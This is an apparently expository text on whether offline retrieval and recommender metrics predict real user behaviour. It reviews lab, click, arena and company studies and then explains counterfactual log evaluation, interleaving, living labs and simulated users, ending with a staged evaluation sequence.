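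### Searchers in the laboratory

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) compared two formulas for ranking newspaper articles, a basic one called TF-IDF and Okapi, a relative of BM25. Their offline measure was average precision. To calculate it, you find the share of results that are relevant from the top of the ranking down to each relevant document, then average those shares. Okapi scored 81% higher than TF-IDF on 14 older topics.

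Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched for answers to six new questions, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. They had 20 minutes for each question. The outcome measure was the share of all correct answers that appeared in the documents they saved.

On these six questions, Okapi's average precision was 17.6% higher, and searchers using it did 18.2% better (0.39 against 0.33). Hersh and colleagues still concluded that offline and user tests don't give the same results, because the user difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.226) and came entirely from the Cuban sugar question. But the offline gain was just as uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.24 in a paired t-test on the six published differences in average precision. The experiment was too small to show whether offline and user results agree.

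Results on individual questions are better evidence that offline results and results with real users can diverge. On a question about declining birth rates, average precision more than quadrupled, but searchers' results did not improve. Average precision fell on two other questions, where searchers did no worse.

Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), summarise three later studies and add a larger one of their own. In the table, MAP (mean average precision) is the mean of average precision over all topics, and bpref is a similar measure that ignores unjudged documents.

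| Study | Offline scores compared | People and topics | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turpin and Hersh (2001) | Two systems, MAP 0.27 and 0.35 | 24 people, 6 questions | No significant difference in questions answered |
| Allan and colleagues (2005) | Artificial result lists, bpref 0.50 to 0.98 | 33 people, 45 topics | Significant differences in facts found, but only over parts of the range |
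| Turpin and Scholer (2006) | Artificial result lists, MAP 0.55 to 0.95 | 30 people, 50 topics | No significant link with the time to find one relevant document; a small gain in the number found in five minutes |
| Al-Maskari and colleagues | Best and worst of three engines for each topic, average precision 0.05 and 0.20 | 56 people, 56 topics | 3.37 relevant documents saved with the better engine, 2.21 with the worse |

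Turpin and Scholer's two tasks suggest that the record may be mixed partly because the offline measure was a poor match for what users had to do. MAP rewards a system for finding every relevant document, but someone who needs only one can usually get it from a mediocre list.

The size of the offline difference also matters. Al-Maskari and colleagues divided their topics into four groups by the gap in average precision between two systems. In the group with the largest gaps, the systems scored 0.05 and 0.47, and people saved 3.16 and 5.00 relevant documents. In the group with the smallest gaps, the systems scored 0.02 and 0.03, and people saved 1.61 and 1.98 relevant documents, a difference that could be due to chance. People's satisfaction followed the offline scores less closely and didn't differ significantly even in the group with the largest gaps.

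This is good evidence that large differences in average precision affect what people find. But the "good system" in the experiment combines the results of whichever engine did best on each topic, an advantage no real engine has. A team comparing two versions of its own retriever will usually see a much smaller difference.

### Clicks on a web search engine

A busy search engine can detect smaller differences between rankers than a laboratory study can. In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, Radlinski and Craswell (2010) studied five pairs of rankers from the normal development of a large commercial engine. Trained judges had graded results for about 12,000 queries. The engine also interleaved each pair's results into one list for real users and recorded which ranker's results they clicked, using roughly 220,000 searches with a click.

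| Pair of rankers | Difference in nDCG at 5 (points out of 100) | Preference in clicks (points above 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| D, small change for rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| E, small change in settings | 0.01 | −0.4 |

The differences fall in the same order in both columns, and their correlation is 0.88. The signs agree in four of the five pairs. The exception is pair E, where the nDCG difference was so close to zero that its direction was uncertain even with 10,000 judged queries, so it hardly counts as a failed prediction. MAP and precision correlated less well with clicks (0.69 and 0.66), but five pairs are too few to show that nDCG is the better predictor.

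Three of the five comparisons involve the same three rankers, and the nDCG gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the evidence is a little weaker than five independent comparisons would be. Still, this is the clearest case of an offline measure agreeing with the behaviour of real searchers on small, realistic changes.

Radlinski and Craswell found that 5,000 judged queries were about as reliable as 50,000 searches with clicks, but most researchers can't get nearly that many queries judged. With 50 to 200 queries, a typical size for a TREC collection, the better ranker scored higher in only 50% to 90% of random samples. A researcher with a small test collection could therefore use the right measure and still choose the worse ranker.

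### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest items such as news stories or hotels, usually without a query. The usual offline test hides part of a user's past behaviour and checks whether the system can predict it. The results of this test have often failed to match those of live comparisons.

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) tested several recommenders on the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline but the worst with live readers. Methods that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate by up to 35%.

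A likely explanation is that readers find popular stories by themselves. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that a perfect predictor of behaviour would recommend the items people were going to choose anyway. It would get a perfect score offline without changing what people choose.

In *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, Beel (2015) reached the similarly negative conclusion that offline evaluation is probably unsuitable for research-paper recommenders. The study used 430,893 recommendations shown to 4,700 users of Docear, a program for organising literature. Offline tests often failed to predict results with users, although they correctly indicated whether to remove stop words (very common words such as "the"). Click-through rates and users' ratings correlated at 0.78,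 so the disagreement is unlikely to come only from using clicks as the measure.

At the travel site Booking.com, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) compared 23 new models with the models they replaced. The correlation between the gain in offline performance and the gain in a business measure was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that a model may already have captured most of the available value and that better click predictions may not lead to more bookings.

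*Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) recounts another common example, Netflix's decision not to deploy the winning entry from its million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings. That decision doesn't show how the entry would have performed with users, because a company can reasonably reject a system that works but costs too much to run. Netflix later provided more relevant evidence, stating that offline results often had only a limited correlation with success after deployment.

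Simulations show that offline measures can predict online results well under favourable conditions. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They scored each one on an initial set of ratings, then let it make recommendations and learn from the simulated users' responses. Better offline scores generally went with higher ratings for the recommended items, but beyond a certain point, further gains in nDCG brought little improvement. The ranking of the recommenders also depended on how much initial data they had.

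The initial ratings in these simulations came from a random sample of users and items. A real log mostly records reactions to items the previous recommender showed, so it contains little information about other items. Krauth and colleagues deliberately removed this bias to isolate other effects. Their result therefore suggests that biased logs, rather than offline testing itself, may explain some of the failures on live sites. It doesn't prove this, because simulated users follow much simpler rules than people do.

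### Votes on answers from search-augmented models

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected the largest public set of user preferences about models that can search the web, which they describe in *Search Arena*. Visitors to a website typed their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models, and could vote for the one they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, 11,650 people produced 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes covering 13 models.

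The questions were very different from those in most benchmarks. Only 19.3% asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or guidance. More than a fifth of conversations had several turns.

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether an automatic score could predict users' votes. For each of 5,103 single-turn contests, GPT-4.1 listed the facts a good answer should contain, about 12 on average, and checked how many each answer covered. A small difference in coverage counted as a tie. The score agreed with users in 54.7% of the contests where they preferred the first model and 52.5% of those where they preferred the second.

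Those figures shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because the score could also produce a tie. The paper's breakdown by language implies that the score ranked the user's less preferred answer higher in roughly 850 contests, compared with 1,862 in which it ranked the preferred answer higher. When neither the user's vote nor the score was a tie, the two agreed about 69% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 contests, and the experts agreed with users 68% of the time when ties were excluded. The samples differ, but the automatic score seems to match users' preferences about as well as an expert who didn't ask the question.

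The score could still rank models well over thousands of contests if its errors were random. But users tended to prefer longer answers, which have room for more facts, so the score and the votes may agree partly because both favor length. The score is also weak evidence that the facts are true. GPT-4.1 drew up its list of facts partly from the two answers being compared, and agreement with users hardly changed when those answers were its only source.

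The votes also have problems. Miroyan and colleagues modelled how votes related to features of the answers. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim beside them were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.27). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Even so, the scores from a benchmark that penalised irrelevant citations might differ from the votes because users hadn't checked whether the citations were relevant.

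### Recent company experiments

A few recent papers compare offline scores with A/B test results, though not for search engines or answer engines. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to a commercial product. A separate language model scored the proposals, and its overall score correlated at 0.67 with A/B test results. Given a random pair of proposals, one that helped and one that hurt, the helpful one would score higher about 87% of the time. This is encouraging for screening ideas, but scoring a written proposal is quite different from scoring a search system's results.

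*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with full A/B tests of 20 candidate models for a tool that suggests code edits to programmers. The tests ran in two phases, and one of the associations between benchmark scores and test results was positive in one phase and negative in the other. The developers treat the results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, and don't claim to have an offline ranking that predicts success with users.

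Other work does not check offline results against live user behaviour. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), a language model grades the top 25 results for matching queries from both arms of an A/B test. The method uses real queries and live results, but the paper checks the grades against human labels, not what searchers did next. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) finds that language models' preferences are consistent with logged behaviour, but says researchers still need to run a live A/B test alongside the models.

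Simulated searchers are not a good substitute for real users. *Evaluating Metric Sensitivity to Offline–Online Alignment in Information Retrieval* (Udagawa, 2026) compared 52 ranking systems using simulated behaviour, and whether higher nDCG predicted better results depended on who was simulated and how. Systems with higher nDCG got more clicks in one simulation, but had slightly more abandoned sessions in another that used a language model as the searcher.

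None of these studies scores a set of search agents on a fixed benchmark and then compares the same agents in a randomised test with users. It is therefore unclear whether a gain like GPT-5's 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus would lead people to rephrase fewer questions, catch more errors or return to the product. Companies that run answer engines could find out from their own experiments, but outsiders can't repeat a test on a private system.

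### Why a weak correlation can mislead

A team normally runs A/B tests only on candidates that did well offline. This removes most of the variation in offline scores and makes them look less informative than they are. If r is the correlation across all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of offline scores among the tested candidates divided by that among all of them, the correlation among the tested ones is

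$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. Suppose r is 0.70 and the team tests only the best tenth. For normally distributed scores, u is about 0.41, and the correlation drops to 0.37.

Noise in the user outcome lowers the correlation further. In the earlier example of a live test with 25,600 visitors per version, the standard error of the difference in rephrasing rates is about 0.35 percentage points. If the candidates' true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, half the variation in the measured results is noise, and the expected correlation is about 0.26. With 20 such tests, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. The team might conclude that its benchmark is useless, even though it had eliminated weak candidates well.

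Booking.com's comparison has an even stronger form of this selection. It included only new models that had succeeded in randomised experiments, so it left out every model that failed with users, whatever its offline result. The near-zero correlation is a good reason not to expect larger offline gains to bring larger business gains among successful models, but it can't show whether offline tests help separate good models from bad ones.

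Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A team choosing among its last three candidates needs to know how well offline scores predict user results among finalists, so the relevant correlation is 0.37. For a team deciding whether to keep using the benchmark as a first filter, it is 0.70. To estimate that second correlation, the team would have to test a random sample of the candidates it rejected offline with real users, which is only reasonable if those candidates are safe and not too bad.

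A weak correlation can also come from one badly built offline test. Hidasi and Czapp criticise ranking the correct item against only 100 randomly chosen alternatives instead of the full catalogue. An item that a recommender ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 in such a test, but no user would see it. They also criticise random splits, which let a system learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. If a test with these faults fails to predict clicks, the sensible response is to fix it and compare its results with clicks again.

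The user outcome may be a weaker measure than the offline result. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) describes a standard measure that counts a suggested product as relevant only if the person buys that exact product within a day of seeing the advert. Buying the same shoes in another colour counts as a failure. Thomas and colleagues note that optimising for clicks didn't help Netflix keep subscribers.

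People can also make up for a poor system by working harder. In the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues, searchers issued an average of 4.09 queries per topic with the worse engine and 3.27 with the better one. With unlimited time, they might have found the same number of documents with both. A study that recorded only whether people succeeded would then have shown no benefit from the better engine, even though it saved them effort.

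### Why a strong correlation may not carry over

Radlinski and Craswell compared versions of one search engine, all of which produced a list of links. Moving a relevant page up such a list makes people more likely to see it, which is a clear reason to expect nDCG to predict clicks. People using an answer engine may never see the list. A search agent can also make up for much of a retriever's weakness by searching again, as GPT-5 did with BM25. A correlation measured on lists of links therefore gives little reason to expect the same relationship in answer engines or search agents.

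The relationship between offline scores and user outcomes can also change as systems improve. Krauth and colleagues found that simulated users' ratings level off at high nDCG. Where this happens, a team that measured the benefit of extra nDCG on weak recommenders would overestimate the benefit of improving a strong one. Similarly, the large effects that Al-Maskari and colleagues found came from engines with very low average precision, which gave many searchers few relevant results.

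A correlation may also depend on a feature that the old systems happened to share. Suppose that among ten answer engines, the ones that cover more facts also write longer answers, and users vote for the longer answers. Coverage will predict the votes well. If a developer builds an engine that covers the same facts in half the words, its coverage score will stay the same, but it may get fewer votes if users were voting for length. It may get more votes if users like shorter answers and chose the longer ones only for the facts in them. Votes on the first ten engines can't distinguish these cases unless some of the answers differ in length but not in coverage.

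The setting in which people use a system also matters. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in a general chat arena. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. In Search Arena, where people expected the models to search, the version without search won 90 contests and lost 126. Its opponents there were various search-enabled models, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But from the chat results alone, an evaluator would have had no reason to think that web search mattered to users overall.

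The change of sign in the GitHub Copilot tests suggests that even one company working on one product can't assume a correlation from one phase will hold in the next. The stricter check is to write down a prediction based on the old correlation before the new system's A/B test begins, then compare it with the result. The Copilot developers note that their fitted lines haven't been tested this way on a candidate held out from the fitting.

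## Methods between the offline benchmark and the live experiment

Offline scores do not reliably predict what users will do, while an A/B test takes weeks and exposes people to a system that may be worse than the current one. Four methods fall between the two. Each keeps some of a benchmark's control and adds something the benchmark leaves out.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Control it keeps | Realism it restores |
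|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual evaluation | A log from a live system that made some choices at random | The estimated result of choosing differently | Many alternatives tested on the same log | Real questions and real reactions |
| Interleaving | Two rankings for each live search | A preference for one ranker | Same person, query and moment for both rankers | Clicks or purchases by real searchers |
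| Living lab | Outside researchers' systems | A comparison with the host's own system | Same host and period for every entrant | Users of a working service |
| Simulated users | A model of a user, with a task | Whole search sessions | Same simulated users for every system | Follow-up questions and the decision to stop |

### Counterfactual evaluation from logs

A log records how people reacted to what the old system showed them. Counterfactual evaluation uses it to estimate how they would have reacted to something else. It works best if the old system made some of its choices at random and recorded the probability of each. The basic method, inverse-propensity estimation, keeps only the sessions in which the old system happened to do what the new one would have done, and divides each result by the probability of that choice:

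$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p_i}$$

For session i, x is the question and any other information available to the system, a is the option it showed, p is its probability of choosing that option, and r is the outcome. The new system would choose π(x), and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if π(x) = a and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an answer engine logs 1,000 sessions and gives each a 20% chance of a new, shorter style of answer. The new style appears in 200 sessions, and the user is satisfied in 120 of them. Each of those 120 sessions counts as 1/0.2, or five, so the estimated satisfaction rate if every session used the new style is 120 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.60.

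That is also the plain satisfaction rate in the 200 sessions, because this log is in effect an A/B test with a 20:80 split. The weights matter when the probability varies. Suppose the engine used the new style for 30% of 500 easy questions and 10% of 500 hard ones, and satisfied 105 of 150 users with easy questions and 15 of 50 with hard ones. The plain rate is still 120/200, or 0.60, but the weighted estimate is now (105/0.3 + 15/0.1)/1,000, or 0.50. The plain rate is too high because easy questions make up three quarters of the sessions with the new style but only half of all sessions.

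The team can reuse the log to evaluate other rules, such as using the new style only for easy questions, without involving more users.

#### Options the old system rarely or never showed

If the old system never used the new style, the log has no matching sessions and the formula returns zero, however good the style is. A partial gap is easier to miss. Suppose the engine never used the new style for 200 medical questions but used it for a quarter of the other 800, and again satisfied 120 of those 200 users. The formula gives 0.48 because it counts every user with a medical question as dissatisfied. Even if the other figures are exact, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68, and a longer log of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

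If the old system rarely used the new style, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. If it used the new style with a probability of 1%, about ten of the 1,000 sessions would match, and each satisfied user in those sessions would add 0.10 to the estimate. The standard error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.05 when the probability is 20%. If 14 sessions happened to match and 11 of those users were satisfied, the estimated satisfaction rate would be 1.10, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

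*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example from advertising. A system with a million and one adverts shows its top-ranked advert 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. Even after a million impressions in a given situation, it has shown most of the others once or not at all. If someone clicks on an advert that was shown once, its estimated click-through rate is 10,000%. Engineers can cap the weights, but then the cap largely determines whether an advert clicked on its only impression scores higher than the current system.

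Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise by combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Suppose the model predicts 55% satisfaction with the new style in every session. In the original example, that means 110 satisfied users among the 200, but 120 were satisfied. The extra ten count five times each, which adds 0.05 to the prediction and gives 0.60 again. When the probability of showing the new style is 1%, this method lowers the standard error from 0.24 to about 0.16, and better predictions would lower it further.

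Conversations and search agents make matches much rarer. If the engine picks a style separately for each answer, only one in 3,125 conversations with five answers will have the new style throughout. Picking one style per conversation avoids this. But an engine that writes freely almost never produces the exact text a new model would write, so the method suits choices among a few options, such as whether to search or which of three retrievers to use.

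#### Tests of the method

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, tested inverse-propensity estimation on a commercial search engine's spelling correction. Someone who types "CCN" may mean the broadcaster CNN or something else, and an outside assessor can't tell which. The engine always searched for its best guess at the query and added other guesses at random, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Over a week in late 2013, this produced about 15 million impressions (result pages shown to users).

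During the same week, the engine ran a different correction rule for other users. The estimates from the log closely matched that rule's actual daily click-through rates, while unweighted averages were much less accurate. The researchers then used such estimates to help choose a new model, which beat the existing one in a two-week A/B test. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable, with few options, heavy traffic and every option tried reasonably often.

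The recorded probabilities also have to be right. Li and colleagues compared how often each option appeared with how often it should have appeared under the recorded probabilities, and such checks exposed faults in earlier versions of their data. In the example with 1,000 sessions, the new style should appear about 200 times, give or take 13, so 260 appearances would suggest a mistake.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Binshuang Li, 2026) benchmarks when such estimates fail. It covers choosing which people to treat on a limited budget, such as which customers get a special offer, but the statistical problem is the same. The benchmark counts an estimate as a failure if it is typically off by more than 10%. When the old system's choices were least random, inverse-propensity estimates failed in 8.3% of cases if the old system scored people the way the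 new one did, 13.3% if it used another plausible score, and 31.7% if its score was unrelated.

The damage was even greater when the benchmark replaced the true probabilities with ones estimated from the log. The overall failure rate rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the estimation method, though doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The logs were synthetic, and Li warns that their probabilities were unusually hard to estimate, so the failure rate might rise less with a real log. A search team can avoid the problem by recording each probability when the system makes the choice.

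The benchmark also tested a common warning sign, the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision. It identified risky logs fairly well but was poor at showing which of several new rules to trust within one log, which is what a team with a single log usually needs to know.

### Interleaving two rankings

Radlinski and Craswell collected their click preferences by interleaving, which mixes two rankers' results into one list. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's version, which takes results from each ranker in turn, much as two captains pick teams.

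Suppose the old ranker returns a, b, c, d, e and the new one returns b, c, a, f, g. After a coin toss, the old ranker goes first and picks a, and the new ranker picks b. The next unused item for both rankers is c, so c joins the list without being assigned to a team. The old ranker then picks d, and the new one picks f because its third result, a, is already in the list.

| Position | Item | Team |
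|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Old |
| 2 | b | New |
| 3 | c | Neither |
| 4 | d | Old |
| 5 | f | New |

Someone who chooses f gives the new ranker a win, and someone who chooses c favours neither. If the coin had landed the other way, the list would have been b, a, c, f, d. Over many searches, each ranker gets the higher place in half of the pairs, so people's habit of choosing results near the top doesn't favour either ranker.

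An A/B test compares different groups of people, and people's needs and habits vary widely. Interleaving removes much of that variation by letting the same person choose between both rankers' results. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) cites studies in which interleaving was 10 to 100 times as efficient as A/B testing. At Airbnb, where the outcome is a booking and people may search for days before making one, Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test did. They also tested a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a result, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic.

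For 29 rankers that went through both interleaving and A/B tests with little or no change in between, the two results agreed in direction 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. With so few rankers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Interleaving is good enough for choosing which rankers to A/B test, but a team that skipped the A/B test would sometimes launch the wrong ranker.

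Some disagreements between interleaving and A/B tests arise because interleaving measures which items people prefer when they see both rankers' results. It can therefore mislead when a ranker's results are meant to work together, as in a list designed for variety. For example, one Airbnb ranker rearranged its listings to serve a second goal besides bookings. Bookings held steady in the A/B test, where people saw its whole list, but its listings lost badly in the interleaved list, where they appeared beside more attractive ones from the old ranker.

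#### Why a written answer is hard to interleave

The sentences of a written answer depend on each other even more than the results in a list do. If one engine writes that cooked rice keeps for four days and another gives a shorter limit with a warning about cooling, alternating their sentences would produce a contradictory answer that neither engine would give. There is also no obvious way to assign credit, because a satisfied reader may not click on anything.

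If a team mixed the passages from two retrievers before the generator wrote the answer, counting the citations to each retriever's passages would measure which ones the generator tends to cite rather than which ones readers prefer. Search Arena instead has the same person compare two complete answers side by side, although people don't normally read two answers and vote.

Airbnb's second method may be easier to adapt. For each search, the site runs both rankers but shows only one list. If the person books one of the results, the site compares that result's position in the two lists. Across 30 experiments, the method's main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results. The method works less well when both rankers learn from people's behaviour during the test, because the ranker that makes better use of this information also benefits from clicks on the other ranker's results.

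An answer engine could similarly write two answers, show one, and check whether the other also cites the page that the reader opened. This would avoid showing readers contradictory answers, but it would provide no data on readers who opened no page.

### Living labs

Interleaving and randomised logs require a live service, which most academic researchers don't have. In a living lab, a service runs systems from outside researchers on some of its searches. The best-documented attempts involve academic search engines.

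*OpenSearch* (Jagerman, Balog and de Rijke, 2018) reports on TREC OpenSearch, which ran in 2016 and 2017. Participating search engines supplied frequent queries from their logs, with up to 100 candidate documents for each. Research teams ranked the documents and uploaded their rankings in advance. When a visitor typed one of those queries, the search engine interleaved a team's ranking with its own and recorded the clicks. Interleaving protected visitors from a very bad ranking, and because teams uploaded their rankings in advance, they didn't need to run a fast, reliable service. However, the design excluded rare queries and any system that adapts to the individual user.

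*Overview of LiLAS 2021* (Schaer, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that removed part of this limitation. Teams could package a complete system for the host to run, so the system could respond to any query. The hosts were LIVIVO, a life sciences search portal, and GESIS Search, which recommended research datasets to people reading social science publications.

| Campaign and round | Site | Result lists shown | Clicks |
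|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch 2016, round 2 | SSOAR (social science) | 8,131 | 14 |
| OpenSearch 2016, round 3 | SSOAR | 20,062 | 210 |
| OpenSearch 2016, round 3 | CiteSeerX (computer science) | 4,829 | 651 |
| OpenSearch 2017, round 1 | SSOAR | 10,511 | 105 |
| LiLAS 2021, round 2 | LIVIVO | 25,830 | 11,562 |
| LiLAS 2021, round 2 | GESIS Search | 12,068 | 250 |

These figures combine all the teams. In the official results from TREC (2017), each of three teams had more than 3,000 impressions but only 30 to 44 clicks. Some of the impressions didn't come from people, since one query reached SSOAR every five minutes throughout the day.

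The best-supported OpenSearch entry won 48 comparisons with CiteSeerX's own ranker, lost 39 and tied 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Jagerman and colleagues estimate that the same ratio would have been significant with 4.7 times as many clicks, or about six months of data. That estimate is optimistic for planning a test, because if the system's true advantage were exactly this large, six months of data would give only about an even chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would take roughly eight times the original number of clicks.

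LiLAS collected enough clicks to evaluate some systems but not others. Systems that had ranked results in advance for selected LIVIVO queries drew only 32 clicks in total in the first round and 35 in the second. The complete systems drew far more, enough to show that two of them were significantly worse than LIVIVO's own ranker. No entry at either site was significantly better than the site's own system. One recommender at GESIS won 62% of its decided comparisons, but it received too few clicks for a meaningful test.

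Living labs showed that outsiders can run controlled experiments on a real service, and that experiments on a small service can detect a clearly worse system. They were much less useful for detecting modest improvements, which usually matter most. The services with enough traffic to detect them were also the hardest to recruit. Jagerman and colleagues found it difficult to persuade large search engines to let outsiders influence their rankings. According to TREC's *Proceedings*, three academic search engines took part in 2016 and only one remained in 2017.

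In *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), Philipp Schaer, one of the LiLAS organisers, proposes replacing short rounds with a permanent lab. Experts would add relevance judgments to a growing, versioned test collection, ordinary visitors would supply clicks, and simulated users would supplement both. This would make better use of sparse traffic, but researchers couldn't learn from it alone how people use a large commercial answer engine.

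### Simulated users

A user simulator is a program that behaves like a person using a search system. Balog and Zhai define it as a rule for choosing the next action:

$$\text{action} = \pi(T, U, S, H)$$

T is the task, U is information about the user, S is the system and H is what has happened so far. The rule can be a few instructions, a set of probabilities estimated from logs, or a language model.

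To build a user simulator for the food-storage example, a team might ask a language model to play a person deciding whether to eat three-day-old rice, and tell it what that person already knows. The simulator types a question, reads the answer, and then opens a citation, asks about reheating, or stops because it has what it needs. The team can run the same simulated person with the old retriever and then with the new one. If the old retriever leads to a vague answer, the simulator can ask a follow-up question that a fixed list wouldn't contain.

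Simulation needs no live traffic and puts nobody at risk, but its results are useful only if the simulator resembles the site's users in the ways that matter. If the simulated queries use too much medical vocabulary, for instance, they may never require the help that real users need.

#### Comparing simulated queries with real ones

In *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the papers' checks on simulated queries into two groups. The first group compares simulated queries with real ones by length, vocabulary or meaning, or by whether human judges can tell them apart. The second compares their effects, such as whether they return the same pages or give each system a similar score.

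A simulated query can pass one kind of check and fail the other. "Rice fridge how long" and "storage time for leftover rice" share only one word but may return nearly the same pages. "Cooked rice fridge" and "cooked rice fridge smell" share three words but express different needs.

Kruff and colleagues compared the measures on four datasets of real and simulated queries. Standard retrieval measures such as nDCG, recall and average precision were highly correlated with one another (0.77 on average), so reporting several of them adds little. Overlap between the returned pages correlated less strongly with query similarity (0.41 on average). Kruff and colleagues recommend combining measures from both families.

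When choosing between retrievers, the most relevant check is whether several systems rank in the same order on simulated queries as on real ones. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes a variant that uses "testers", groups of systems whose expected pattern of performance researchers already know. A simulator has failed if it reverses a well-established order, however natural its queries sound, but it may still fail on a new kind of system even if it reproduces that order.

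#### Comparing whole sessions and ratings

Checking each simulated action separately can miss unrealistic combinations of actions. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compares simulated clicks and sessions with 1,257 real sessions from TREC and 2,000 from logs of the AOL search engine. One simulator, a simple click model, is designed to imitate a language model's behavior, such as looking further down the results and writing wordier follow-up queries. Its clicks were distributed more like real ones on the AOL data than on the TREC data. Yet its sessions were easier to distinguish from real ones on the AOL data, with a score of 0.90 compared with 0.80 on the TREC data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A team that checked only the clicks would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was more realistic on the AOL data.

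Simulators that also rate the system need a separate check. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 LLM-based simulators as users of AI agents on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of multi-turn assistance rather than search. The simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic users. If this also holds for search, a team shouldn't report simulated satisfaction as an estimate of real satisfaction. As with LLM judges, the team could still use the ratings to compare two engines if they inflate both scores equally.

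Aouali and colleagues defend simulation even when it isn't very realistic. They argue that the usual offline scores correlate poorly with live results, and that inverse-propensity estimates are too noisy for systems with many options. They also suggest that a recommender that can't learn what users like in a simple simulated world is unlikely to learn it in the real one.

That is a good argument for using simulation to find broken methods, but a weaker one for launching whichever system scores best in simulation, because a simulator can reward a system for catering to habits that real users don't have. Aouali and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a good simulator may need to be as complex as the recommender it tests.

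### A practical sequence

These methods are most useful in a sequence that starts with a quick, controlled test and adds realism at each step. Airbnb's engineers screen rankers offline in an hour or two, test promising ones with interleaving or the paired-list method, and run weeks-long A/B tests only on those that still look good. The team with the new retriever could follow a similar sequence for its answer engine.

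Before running anything, the team writes down the estimand, which is the quantity it wants to know. An example is the change in the share of visitors who rephrase a question if everyone on the site gets the new retriever for a month. "Is the new retriever better?" is too vague, because higher recall, more accurate answers and fewer rephrased questions could all count as better. The team also decides how large an improvement would justify launching.

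To find the cause of a difference in scores offline, the team runs both retrievers on the same questions and documents, with the same reranker, generator and judge. If the new retriever comes with a new way of splitting pages into passages, the team also tests each change separately. The team then reads some of the answers that changed to check that the new retriever found better evidence and didn't just benefit from a quirk of the judge.

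**Restore one omitted factor at a time.** The team then makes the test more realistic in stages and runs both retrievers at every stage. In this invented example, the offline gain mostly disappears at the third stage:

| Test | Gain in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 7 |
| Questions sampled from the site's log | 6 |
| Same questions, with the engine free to search again | 2 |
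| Same again, with newly captured web pages | 2 |

If the team had changed everything at once, it would have seen the gain fall from 7 points to 2 without knowing why. Now it has good reason to think that repeated searching makes up for much of the old retriever's weakness. It can check whether the new retriever at least reduces the number of searches, which might justify launching it for speed or cost.

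Each stage needs enough questions. If the two versions differ in correctness on 15% of questions, a 2-point gain is twice its standard error at about 1,500 questions. The order of the stages can also matter, because the effect of one factor may depend on another. If the result will decide whether to launch, the team should also test the important combinations of factors.

The choice of method depends on what the offline benchmark is missing. A randomised log suits a choice between a few options, interleaving suits ranked lists, and simulated users can add follow-up questions. Researchers without a service of their own may need a living lab. A team that can safely run a short A/B test with enough visitors may not need any of these methods.

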